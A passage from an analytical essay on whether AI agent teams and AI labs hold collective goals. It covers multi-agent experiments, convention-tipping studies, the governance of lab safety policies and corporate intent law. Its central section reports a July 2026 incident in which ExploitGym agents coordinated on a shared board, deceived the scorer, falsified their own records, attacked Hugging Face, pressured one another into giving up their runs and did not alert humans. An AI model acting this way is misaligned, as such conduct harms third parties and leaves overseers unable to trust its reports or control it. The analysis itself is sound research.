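The faction is unusual, though, because its members and the objectors were copies of the same model. They presumably differed because of their roles and some luck, so an agent that objected in one run might have carried on in the next. A team can also refuse less often than its members even when no agent wants to silence an objector. Suppose each of ten agents has a 50% chance of refusing a task, and any three willing agents can complete it. A single agent would do the task half the time, but the team would do it about 95% of the time. The effect would be smaller in these consultancies, where the same agent always wrote the proposal. An experimenter could test whether a faction won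 by giving that agent the objectors' aims and seeing whether the proposals changed to match.

Objections sometimes left a trace in the final text without producing a compromise. When one agent suggested an unethical strategy, others often added warnings to it instead of rejecting it. In the team's proposal for the bank, the ethical concerns became a plan for documenting compliance, which made the scheme easier to defend and gave nothing to an objector who wanted to protect borrowers.

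Reviewers in the software team also gave way. One programmer asked a colleague to approve a strategy that recommended as much misinformation as possible. The colleague had written a more balanced formula but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make agents less careful, because each assumes someone else is responsible. They support this with examples rather than counts, so we know that agents dropped constraints and ignored objections, but not how much either contributed to the 2.27 points.

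### Teams with mixed instructions

Shen and colleagues also assembled 90 consultancies at random, each with 3 to 16 agents. Some were hierarchies, some had a central hub, some were flat and others had random connections. The arrangement made little difference to either score. This is evidence against the idea that whoever is at the top supplies a team's goals, but it is weak because the agents at the top were copies of the same model as the others and may have had no different goals to supply.

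The mix of instructions mattered more. Some agents had instructions that encouraged them to ignore ethics, and the rest had ordinary ones. The larger the share with ordinary instructions, the higher the ethics score and the lower the business score. The experiment varied how many agents had each kind of instruction, so it didn't isolate the influence of any single agent. The analysis also doesn't show whether the scores shifted gradually, as the bargain view predicts, or jumped suddenly, as they would if one faction had full control. It fitted a straight line to the scores, which makes a jump look gradual.

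If the two kinds of agent had struck a good bargain, it should have been hard to improve one score without lowering the other. Only some of the 90 consultancies reached this point. According to the appendix, all of those that did were uniform, with either every agent or no agent told to ignore ethics, though the main text says only that they were "often" uniform. Adding a few agents that ignored ethics to an ordinary team lowered its ethics score without a proportionate gain for the client. The mixed teams apparently hadn't traded concessions as the invented lab's product and safety groups did over two models, and their members may just have hindered one another.

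### Committed minorities

Other experiments measure more precisely how many agents with a fixed aim are needed to change a group's behavior. They use the naming game, in which two agents at a time each choose a word from a list and succeed if they choose the same one. The agents remember their recent rounds but never see the whole population. After many rounds, they usually all settle on one word, although any other would have worked as well.

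In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli let groups of language models settle on a word, then added committed agents that always used a different one. The whole population adopted the committed agents' word if their share exceeded a threshold, and otherwise ended up in a mixed state. The threshold ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67% with Llama-2-70b-Chat, depending on the model and the pair of words. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a population that had settled on the weaker of two words abandoned it even without committed agents.

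In experiments with human players, the threshold was about 25%. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found no single threshold for AI agents. They tested every pair from a set of eight words for emotions, using populations of four small models and a mathematical model of very large populations. These are some of the thresholds for a DeepSeek model, with the words numbered I to VIII.

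| Change | Committed share needed | Share needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| From VI to V | 3% | over 63% |
| From V to I | 21% | 29% |
| From VIII to II | none | impossible |

The table shows that a committed minority can look like a perfect winning faction, ignoring the other agents while they end up following it, even when it has little or no influence. A 3% minority that gets the population to switch from VI to V succeeds mostly because the other agents already leaned that way, and it would fail completely if it wanted the reverse. A minority that promoted II to a population using VIII would succeed without any influence. In Brian Barry's terms, this is luck rather than decisiveness, and we can detect it by giving the minority the opposite aim.

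Flint and colleagues also found that a committed group can sometimes succeed indirectly, by moving the population first to an intermediate word and then to the one it wants. This can work with fewer committed agents than the direct route, and occasionally when the direct route is impossible. Similarly, a chair can order votes so that an option she doesn't want eliminates one she fears. However, fewer than 10% of the routes with one intermediate word required less total commitment than the direct change.

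In these populations, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) instead connects each agent to only some of the others and places the committed agents among the best connected, among the least connected or at random. It defines the threshold as the smallest share of committed agents that changes the population's word in half of 200 runs. Comparing the placements separates the effect of how many committed agents there are from the effect of where they are in the network, which a study of a real team would also need to do.

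*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites recent warnings that language models behave inconsistently and with bias in simulations of society. This is a serious problem when the models are used to learn about people, but less so here, because the question is how AI agents themselves behave. A bigger limitation is that the agents have nothing at stake in choosing a word. Their only reason to resist a change is that others haven't made it yet, whereas agents trained to avoid harm may have other reasons. The researchers also programmed the committed agents never to change, so the experiments show what a faction could do but not that one would form.

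### The message board of July 2026

Flint and colleagues mention a case in which agents that were supposed to run in isolation found a shared channel, developed conventions within hours and agreed within days on a course of action outside their tasks. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI fits this description. Wijk and colleagues investigated that incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks.

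OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 ended up on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Together they tried to deceive the scoring program and falsified parts of their own records. About 700 of them also joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

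About ten hours after the board opened, an agent took over the notes of an earlier one that had the same task and less time left. It decided to delegate and sent other agents hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July as other coordinators became busier. The agents it assigned work to often passed on parts of that work. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to this coordinator, which suggests a true share between 15% and 50%.

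The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. A shared item could have an owner, and agents posted words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to stop others from acting. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't answer. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked up how an earlier team had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

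Other agents paid less attention to the rules. One gave its colleagues only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none replied. Some ignored holds, and others complained about it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages so that readers could check who had sent them. Agents that discovered the board after 13 July also adopted the practice. Rules that outlast the members who made them are a sign of organisation, but a group can share rules without sharing a goal, as drivers do.

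### Runs given up for the group

Some of the agents' experiments could end the run of the agent that carried them out, leaving it no chance to complete its own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to volunteer. A number of agents volunteered, and several runs ended as a result. One agent promised to take part, reasoning "We should obey collective", but later tried to postpone. It appears to have given in after another agent told it that the results would help hundreds of others.

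These sacrifices are the most striking evidence that the agents served a goal beyond their own. But many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen an answer they believed would disqualify them. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated, then reasoned "Our own utility maybe already near zero" and went ahead. The agent that first suggested one kind of experiment prepared its own version but dropped it after estimating that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. An agent that cares mostly about its own task and a little about others would behave much the same way.

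The agents did constantly help one another in ways that took less effort, such as sharing discoveries that were no use for their own tasks and passing on their notes when their runs were about to end. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

### Why agents joined, and why a few did not

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the records of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour. They found these reasons in the text that the 100 agents produced as they worked. An agent could have several.

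| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was being tested on | 25 |
| Helping other agents, or returning help | 21 |

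About 60% seemed mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or earlier attempts. Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or division of labour, which suggests that most didn't need an order. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and the reasons an agent writes down may not fully explain why it acts.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

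At least one agent declined to take part, on the grounds that the activity was malicious. Another kept using access it shouldn't have had, but decided not to shut down or delete any of Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of some restricted data. Another agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. An ethical objection could therefore change what another agent did when the board had a recognised way of making it. The investigators found three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none that did.

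### How much the investigation can show

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, and their evidence covered just over 90% of the activity on the board. OpenAI defined the period they could examine, could remove confidential details, and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The agreed scope did not include how the models came to behave this way during training. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

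Wijk and colleagues also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They warn that it may have made the agents' behaviour look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. A reader that readily describes a collection of messages as a plan will also tend to conclude that the group has a goal.

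Nearly all the records came from agents that used the board, so the records don't show how the tens of thousands of other agents would have behaved if they had found it.

### Four explanations of the incident

If the agents were pursuing the coordinator's goal, that goal should explain what the others did. The coordinator clearly had some influence. One line of research had largely died out until the coordinator made it a priority and found new agents to work on it. But other agents were already working on most of its projects when it began assigning them, so it may often have organised work they would have done anyway. The group's most serious act, the attack on Hugging Face, grew out of a search that a different agent had started, and other agents coordinated most of it.

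The attack might still have depended on its leaders. The eleven agents that appeared most important to coordinating it had all stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. But a large share of the other agents stopped at the same time, probably because something outside their control ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut the rest out the next day. We therefore can't tell how the attack would have gone without its leaders.

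There is little sign that the agents bargained with each other. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades, such as an agent offering to guard another's files in return for the same protection, but these were a tiny share of the messages. The agents disagreed about methods, risks and who should act, but hardly at all about their goals, so they had little to bargain over. The vetoes gave individual agents some influence, but nothing forced anyone to respect a veto.

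The agents' agreement is easy to explain if similar models were facing similar tasks. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had impossible tasks and the same mistaken belief about how the scorer would judge them. These similarities would explain why they joined so readily and why 97 out of 100 had the same interest. They would also explain why the agents understood messages that seem too short to make sense, and why two of them separately invented personal mailboxes within about five hours.

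If the agents had only been similar, they would more likely have made 700 separate attempts than one joint attempt. Instead, they divided up the work, waited for one another's permission and gave up runs to help agents with different tasks. The copies may also have shared a tendency to cooperate. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may have had this effect. The problem with this explanation is that a shared tendency could account for almost any behaviour the agents had in common.

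The way the agents treated the board gives the unified view some support. Some saw it as an authority that could approve or forbid an action, and a few took their concerns to it instead of to a human. When one approach to deceiving the scorer failed, the agents tried others, and new agents continued the work of those that had stopped. Together they achieved things that one agent probably couldn't have, however long it ran. A group with a goal behaves this way, but most of these agents already had that goal themselves. The case of the three reviewers is different, because their lab reached a decision that all of them opposed.

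Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% on 11 July, after one agent found a way in and another posted a confirmation. We can't tell how much of the rise was due to imitation, because the discovery gave every agent that wanted information about the scorer its own reason to join. So although the rise looks like a committed minority winning over a population, it differs from the naming game, where agents change their word only because others use it.

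The explanation that fits best is that the aim came from similar models having similar tasks, and the board turned it into a joint effort with some rules and leaders of its own. To test this, researchers could run the same agents without a board, and then with a board but a mixture of models and tasks. If just as many agents attempted the attack without a board, the group would have added organisation but no new aim. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run such a test because they had no access to the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could no longer use it either.

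## Reading a purpose out of a written safety policy

Investigators of the July 2026 incident could read what the agents wrote to one another, but someone who wants to know the purpose of a lab's safety policy usually has only the finished text. Several people drafted it, others approved it, and the drafts and arguments mostly stay inside the company. Courts have long faced the same difficulty with statutes, which hundreds of legislators may have voted on, and with companies accused of crimes. Judges, unlike philosophers, have to settle the question, because a verdict may depend on what a parliament meant or what a company knew.

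### Whether a legislature has intentions

In *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992), the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that a legislature has no intention of its own for judges to find. Its members do, but they may support a bill for different reasons, and some vote for it only in return for help with another bill. Arrow's theorem adds a further problem, since which bill passes may depend on who chose the order of the votes. On this argument, judges who appeal to legislative intent are picking one of many intentions and attributing it to the whole legislature.

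Suppose the invented lab's three groups vote on its safety policy clause by clause.

| Clause | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts test every model | safety, research | product |
| Tests end after 60 days | product, research | safety |
| Selected customers may buy a model that fails | product, safety | research |

Each clause passes, though no group wanted all three. Later, the outside experts haven't finished testing a model by the 60th day. The product group thinks this should count as a pass, and the safety group thinks it should count as a failure. If Shepsle is right, looking for the lab's intention won't settle the dispute, because only the groups have intentions, and those conflict.

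The legal philosopher Richard Ekins replied to this kind of scepticism in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012). He argued that legislators share a standing plan to make law together by a certain procedure, under which a bill that wins a majority becomes the act of them all, including those who voted against it. The bill is a more specific plan, which members have in front of them when they vote, and the legislature intends to carry it out for the reasons that make sense of it. That intention isn't a sum or an average of what members privately hope to gain, so a member who votes for a tax in return for a committee seat has still voted for the plan in the bill.

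On this account, the product group can't claim that the lab never intended outside testing, because the group accepted the procedure that produced the clause. The reasons for the clauses are also evident. If unfinished tests counted as passed, the lab could pass any model by giving the experts access on the 59th day. But if unfinished tests counted as failed, the time limit would do little to speed up a general release, which was presumably its point. Ekins's method shows that the lab intended both the tests and the limit, but the plan the groups adopted doesn't cover tests that are unfinished when the limit expires.

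Some American judges, most prominently Frank Easterbrook, treat many statutes as deals. They enforce only the agreed terms, because going further would give one side something it failed to win in the negotiations. Such a judge would conclude that the lab has no rule for unfinished tests and must make one. This approach fits the bargain view, while Ekins's is closer to the unified view. Shepsle's argument is consistent with either a winning faction or a result that nobody's goal explains.

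People disagree less about a clause's immediate purpose than about its ultimate one. All three groups know that the first clause is there to get outsiders to test the models, but they might disagree about whether the lab wants this to prevent harm, satisfy regulators or reassure customers. The vote doesn't show which of these is the lab's reason.

### How courts attribute intentions to companies

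Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, so courts need a way to find one in a company. English judges traditionally looked for the company's "directing mind and will", a phrase from a 1915 case, and counted only the thoughts of people at the top. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket had advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged the full price, because the shop's manager hadn't checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds wasn't part of Tesco's directing mind, and overturned the company's conviction.

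This rule makes large companies hard to convict, because their directors seldom handle the details. The prosecution of the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise* collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors couldn't show that any one person who was senior enough was guilty. A 2023 act therefore makes a company guilty of fraud, bribery and other economic crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the company's activities. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the rule to other crimes.

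Both English rules resemble the faction view, because they treat the minds of a few people as the company's mind. But those people count because of their position, whether or not they got their way.

Under American federal law, a company's intention can come from much further down the hierarchy. Since the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction in 1909, a company has been liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. In a 1972 case, a purchasing agent at a Hilton hotel threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a local business association. His superiors had told him not to do this, but the court still held the company liable. This rule differs from all three views because an employee who had lost every argument inside the company could still supply its intention.

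American courts have also added together what different employees know. The Bank of New England had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, and a customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The trial judge told jurors that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, and an appeal court approved this in 1987. Under this rule, as in the premise-driven method, a group can hold a conclusion that none of its members has drawn. Aims are harder to add together than knowledge, however, and later courts have been reluctant to attribute a dishonest intention to a company whose employees each meant no harm.

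Australia's Criminal Code of 1995 comes closest to the unified view. Prosecutors can prove a company's state of mind by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Culture includes attitudes, rules and habitual practices in the whole company or the part where the offence took place. A habit can therefore outweigh a written policy that nobody follows. Prosecutors have rarely used this test, perhaps because culture is hard to prove.

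Suppose a law makes it a crime to knowingly release a model that has failed a safety test, and that all these rules could apply to it. The invented lab releases such a model without its directors' knowledge. We can compare three versions of what happened:

- Scattered knowledge. A tester knows that version 12 failed, and an engineer knows that version 12 is going out. Neither knows both, because staff habitually hold back test results that might delay a launch.
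- A junior engineer. One engineer knows both facts and hides the failure to meet the launch date, in a lab that otherwise enforces its rules strictly.
- The head of product. The same thing happens in the same strict lab, but the person responsible runs the whole product group.

| Rule | Scattered knowledge | Junior engineer | Head of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing mind | not guilty | not guilty | probably not guilty |
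| Senior manager | not guilty | not guilty | guilty |
| Any employee's crime | not guilty | guilty | guilty |
| Pooled knowledge | guilty | guilty | guilty |
| Corporate culture | guilty | not guilty | probably not guilty |

In the last case, Australian prosecutors could instead use a rule about senior managers, under which the lab might be guilty unless it had taken proper care to prevent the offence.

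When the knowledge is scattered, the lab is at fault under pooling because of what the tester and the engineer knew, and under the culture test because of the habit that kept them from telling each other. If the test result had gone astray through a single clerical error, the lab would still be at fault under pooling but not under the culture test. The culture test, unlike pooling, can therefore distinguish a lasting disposition of the lab from a by-product of its procedures.

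Lawmakers also choose such rules to deter crime and to make cases easier to prove, so a guilty verdict against a company is weak evidence that it literally intended anything. The rules are more useful for deciding which facts to collect: who held authority, what each person knew, and what staff usually did.

### Who answers for a team of AI agents

All these rules assume that a court can identify the people involved. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) asks what the law should do about AI agents that copy themselves, merge and disappear. In its example, an AI agent offers to improve someone's home internet connection and makes seventeen copies of itself. The copies consult models from other companies, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims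 the one that approved the plan.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity links each action by an AI to a human who may have to answer for it. Thick identity identifies the AI agents themselves as lasting units with stable and coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs both, because people can't supervise everything their agents do, and a penalty won't deter an agent if a different agent receives it. The argument requires only that AI agents respond to incentives, not that they are conscious.

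Thin identity would be fairly easy to establish for the July 2026 incident, since OpenAI ran all the agents. To establish thick identity, a court would have to decide whether the 1,200 or so agents on the message board were one agent, 1,200 agents or several shifting teams. Someone asking whether the group had a goal of its own faces the same question.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Identifiable humans would own it, but AI agents would run it, and it could hold property, make contracts and go to court. The owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions on to other agents. Only actions carrying the certificate would legally count as the A-corp's. French's corporate decision structures similarly determine which actions are the corporation's, but in an A-corp software would check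 each action. Boer and Sileno point out that the design of a distributed AI system also distributes powers, duties and burdens of proof, and the certificate would make that distribution explicit.

The certificate provides thin identity, because every A-corp has a registered owner. Thick identity is supposed to emerge from competition. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager has good reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A manager that chooses badly will waste its A-corp's resources, and eventually the A-corp will fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to have coherent goals, generally those of their top AI managers. They therefore predict something like the faction view for AI organisations, but derive it from incentives and selection instead of Arrow's theorem.

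The July incident shows two limits of this proposal. An agent needs a certificate to sign a contract, but not to break into a computer or post on an unauthorised message board. Selection also takes time, so an A-corp with bad goals could do serious harm before it ran out of money. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough and discuss legal requirements to use A-corps. Their proposal would clarify who is responsible for an authorised team but would do less to identify the goals of an unauthorised one.

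### Decisions under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has thresholds for AI that could help make chemical or biological weapons, that could sabotage important work, or that automates research. The research threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and this seems likely to speed progress further. If models normally improved ninefold in a year by some measure, doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, or 81-fold.

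Anthropic itself judges whether it has crossed a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company stated that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before stated that its newest released model had not met it. The statements are compatible because the threshold covers both expected and observed progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the threshold, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR could publish this disagreement, although Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review. Under the policy, however, an outside reviewer's opinion cannot trigger the threshold.

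Several of the policy's duties apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. But the rate of progress isn't a property of one model. After the filing, someone could argue that Anthropic had such a model or soon would, while someone else could argue that only its general rate of progress had qualified. If the duties depend on which reading is right, whoever interprets the policy has considerable power.

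That person is usually the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about developing or releasing models. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. If both must consent, each has half the formal voting power, but the officer has less influence than that if the chief executive can replace the officer at will.

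Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors, normally learn of these decisions afterwards. They must explicitly approve a decision when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models would pose similar risks anyway. All four parties then have a veto. But someone first has to judge whether this argument plays a "major role", and the officer's duties include interpreting the policy. The officer may therefore influence whether the board and the trust get a vote, much as a chair can influence a decision by setting the agenda.

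In April, Anthropic (2026) gave the trust two other powers that don't depend on the officer. The trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. An outside review is required if a report covers highly capable models and its public version omits important information. Any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that the omissions are serious enough to meet that condition.

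The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This gives the chief executive and the officer some control over the agenda. Suppose the board prefers a strict new rule to a moderate one, and a moderate one to the present rule. If the chief executive and the officer propose only the moderate rule, the board will approve it. The trust is in a weaker position. It can block a decision that relies on comparisons with competitors, but it can't block an amendment that removes this power. It can only advise against the amendment or, over time, appoint directors who would reject it.

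The main exceptions concern competition. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it must delay until it matches them. Neither duty applies if even one close competitor has weak safeguards, though Anthropic may still pause voluntarily. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced such a pause in general releases.

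### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, covers severe harms from AI abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used version 2 to place a model at the "Critical" level for the first time.

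Under the 2025 text, staff report their test results to a Safety Advisory Group, which assesses them and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework go through the advisory group and then the same decision-makers. The main difference from Anthropic's procedure is that OpenAI's board can step in after a change, whereas Anthropic's board has to approve it first.

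OpenAI also judges for itself when it reaches a threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it wrote that test results and expert assessments had led it to conclude the night before that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee. "May" is weaker than "must", although a blog post doesn't by itself amend the framework.

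The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to lower its required safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Under Anthropic's rule, what competitors do affects a duty to delay rather than the level of protection required, so the two companies could respond differently to the same rival.

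Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives committees a larger role. Under the February 2025 version, staff were to draw up a response when they found that a model was approaching a critical capability level. Company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council were then to review and approve it. The text named no one who could overrule these bodies and gave no detailed procedure for amendments. Google also wrote that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

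Google has since revised the framework, and these arrangements may have changed. Rijo reported in *Google raises security to level 2+* (September 2026) that Google had added a tracked capability level below some of its main limits. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses a model against both the tracked levels and the main limits, and includes independent outside testing. An earlier warning level gives committees more time to prepare, but it doesn't change who decides how to respond.

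| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges that a threshold is crossed | The company, through its experts and the two people who approve Risk Reports | The company, after its advisory group assesses the evidence | The company, after its own evaluations |
| Who advises | Staff and outside reviewers | Safety Advisory Group | Evaluation and safety staff |
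| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Who can overrule | Board and trust, if the case depends heavily on comparisons with competitors | Board | Nobody named |
| Who amends the text | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | Leadership, advised by the group | No detailed rule |
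| Main exception | Duties to delay depend on competitors' position | Safeguards may fall if a competitor lacks them | Adoption may depend on other companies |

The table leaves out the people who produce the evidence. According to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian report that cites the *Financial Times*, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July and divided the work among other teams. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that 90 people who assess the risks of Google's Gemini models would move from DeepMind to the unit that handles public policy. Neither change required a new clause about who decides, but each could affect which results the decision-makers see and how fully they understand them.

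### Which clauses could bind future leaders

A clause can bind future leaders if someone else can notice a breach and impose consequences for it. Anthropic must share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. New leaders could stop sharing future reports, but those employees would still know what the last one said. The policy also protects staff who report violations and bars contracts that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns. Leaders can still weaken the policy, but Anthropic must publish any change by the day it takes effect, so a secret change would be a breach.

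A new chief executive of Anthropic can't amend the policy without the board, but a new board that agreed with the chief executive could amend almost anything. Because they could do so by the ordinary procedure, a commitment in the policy binds Anthropic's leaders only until they want badly enough to change it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version replaced that commitment.

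Legislation could bind AI labs more firmly. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But Anthropic addresses such requirements in separate documents, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for these requirements in May while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. A regulator may therefore be able to enforce one document while the company's wider aims are in another.

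Other clauses mainly record what the present leaders want. Anthropic's policy requires the company to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it calls ambitious but achievable and not "hard commitments". The company can change these goals, though it says it will "strive to avoid" lowering them just because it has failed to meet them. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the policy is a plan of action and that readers have to trust the company, which can change the text at any time. He still thinks the approvals by executives, the board and the trust matter, because they give people a chance to say no.

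His reading fits the wording well, but a goal that isn't binding can still influence people. Anthropic hopes that publishing its goals will push different parts of the company to do work they would otherwise put off. As Dennett argued about individuals, stating a desire can create a reason to satisfy it. If staff later organised their budgets and schedules around a goal that no current leader had chosen, this would be evidence that the goal had become the lab's own.

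Some clauses look like compromises. Anthropic acknowledges that its Roadmap goals can require sacrifices from parts of the company and conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to unredacted Risk Reports. Now at least 200 people receive them, and the rest receive versions with as little removed as possible. This gives something both to those who want openness and to those who want secrecy. OpenAI's exception concerning competitors likewise permits it to lower safeguards, but only under certain conditions.

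But a single author who valued both openness and secrecy could have written the same clause. A reader can split almost any qualified sentence into concessions to two sides, just as anyone can split a model's probabilities into imaginary sub-agents. Drafts that showed one group adding the permission and another adding the conditions would be much better evidence of a bargain. Without such drafts, the wording shows that the policy serves conflicting aims, but not that different people held them.

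Authors' later explanations are also less helpful than they seem. The research threshold of February 2026 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean that AI capabilities improved twice as fast, or that researchers became twice as productive, which might speed up progress by much less. In April, Anthropic changed the wording and explained that it had meant the first reading. Courts usually give little weight to what legislators say about a statute after passing it, because people may remember intending whatever suits them now. On Ekins's account, the new wording is stronger evidence than the explanation because it is part of the plan the board adopted.

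The Australian test would also require evidence of how staff use the text. Anthropic plans to have outsiders review about once a year whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. Such a review could show that the right people signed the required reports, but it doesn't cover whether the decisions were good. A lab could follow every procedure and still have a culture in which nobody expects a test result to stop a launch.

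## What AI labs did when safety rules became costly

A safety rule that requires no sacrifice reveals little about a lab's goals, because every group in the lab can accept it. The groups' aims diverge when keeping the rule would mean giving up a launch, a lead over rivals or a large amount of computing power. The lab may then follow its written rule, or it may do something else because a different group has gained power or because its groups have compromised. Outside pressure may also be so strong that any leadership would act the same way. These explanations can overlap. Dramatic cases are also overrepresented in the public record, since journalists and courts seldom hear about rules that people quietly kept.

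### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. The board said it remained committed to the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit all humanity. Altman returned as chief executive four days later.

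OpenAI's directors formally had all the power. The six were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. If dismissing Altman needed a majority of all six, and he and Brockman would have voted against it, the three outsiders couldn't have done it without Sutskever, and all four had to agree. Toner testified in 2026, in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that a starting point for the dismissal was Sutskever confiding his concerns to her, according to the Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*. RTÉ reports that Sutskever testified he had spent about a year gathering evidence for directors that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying".

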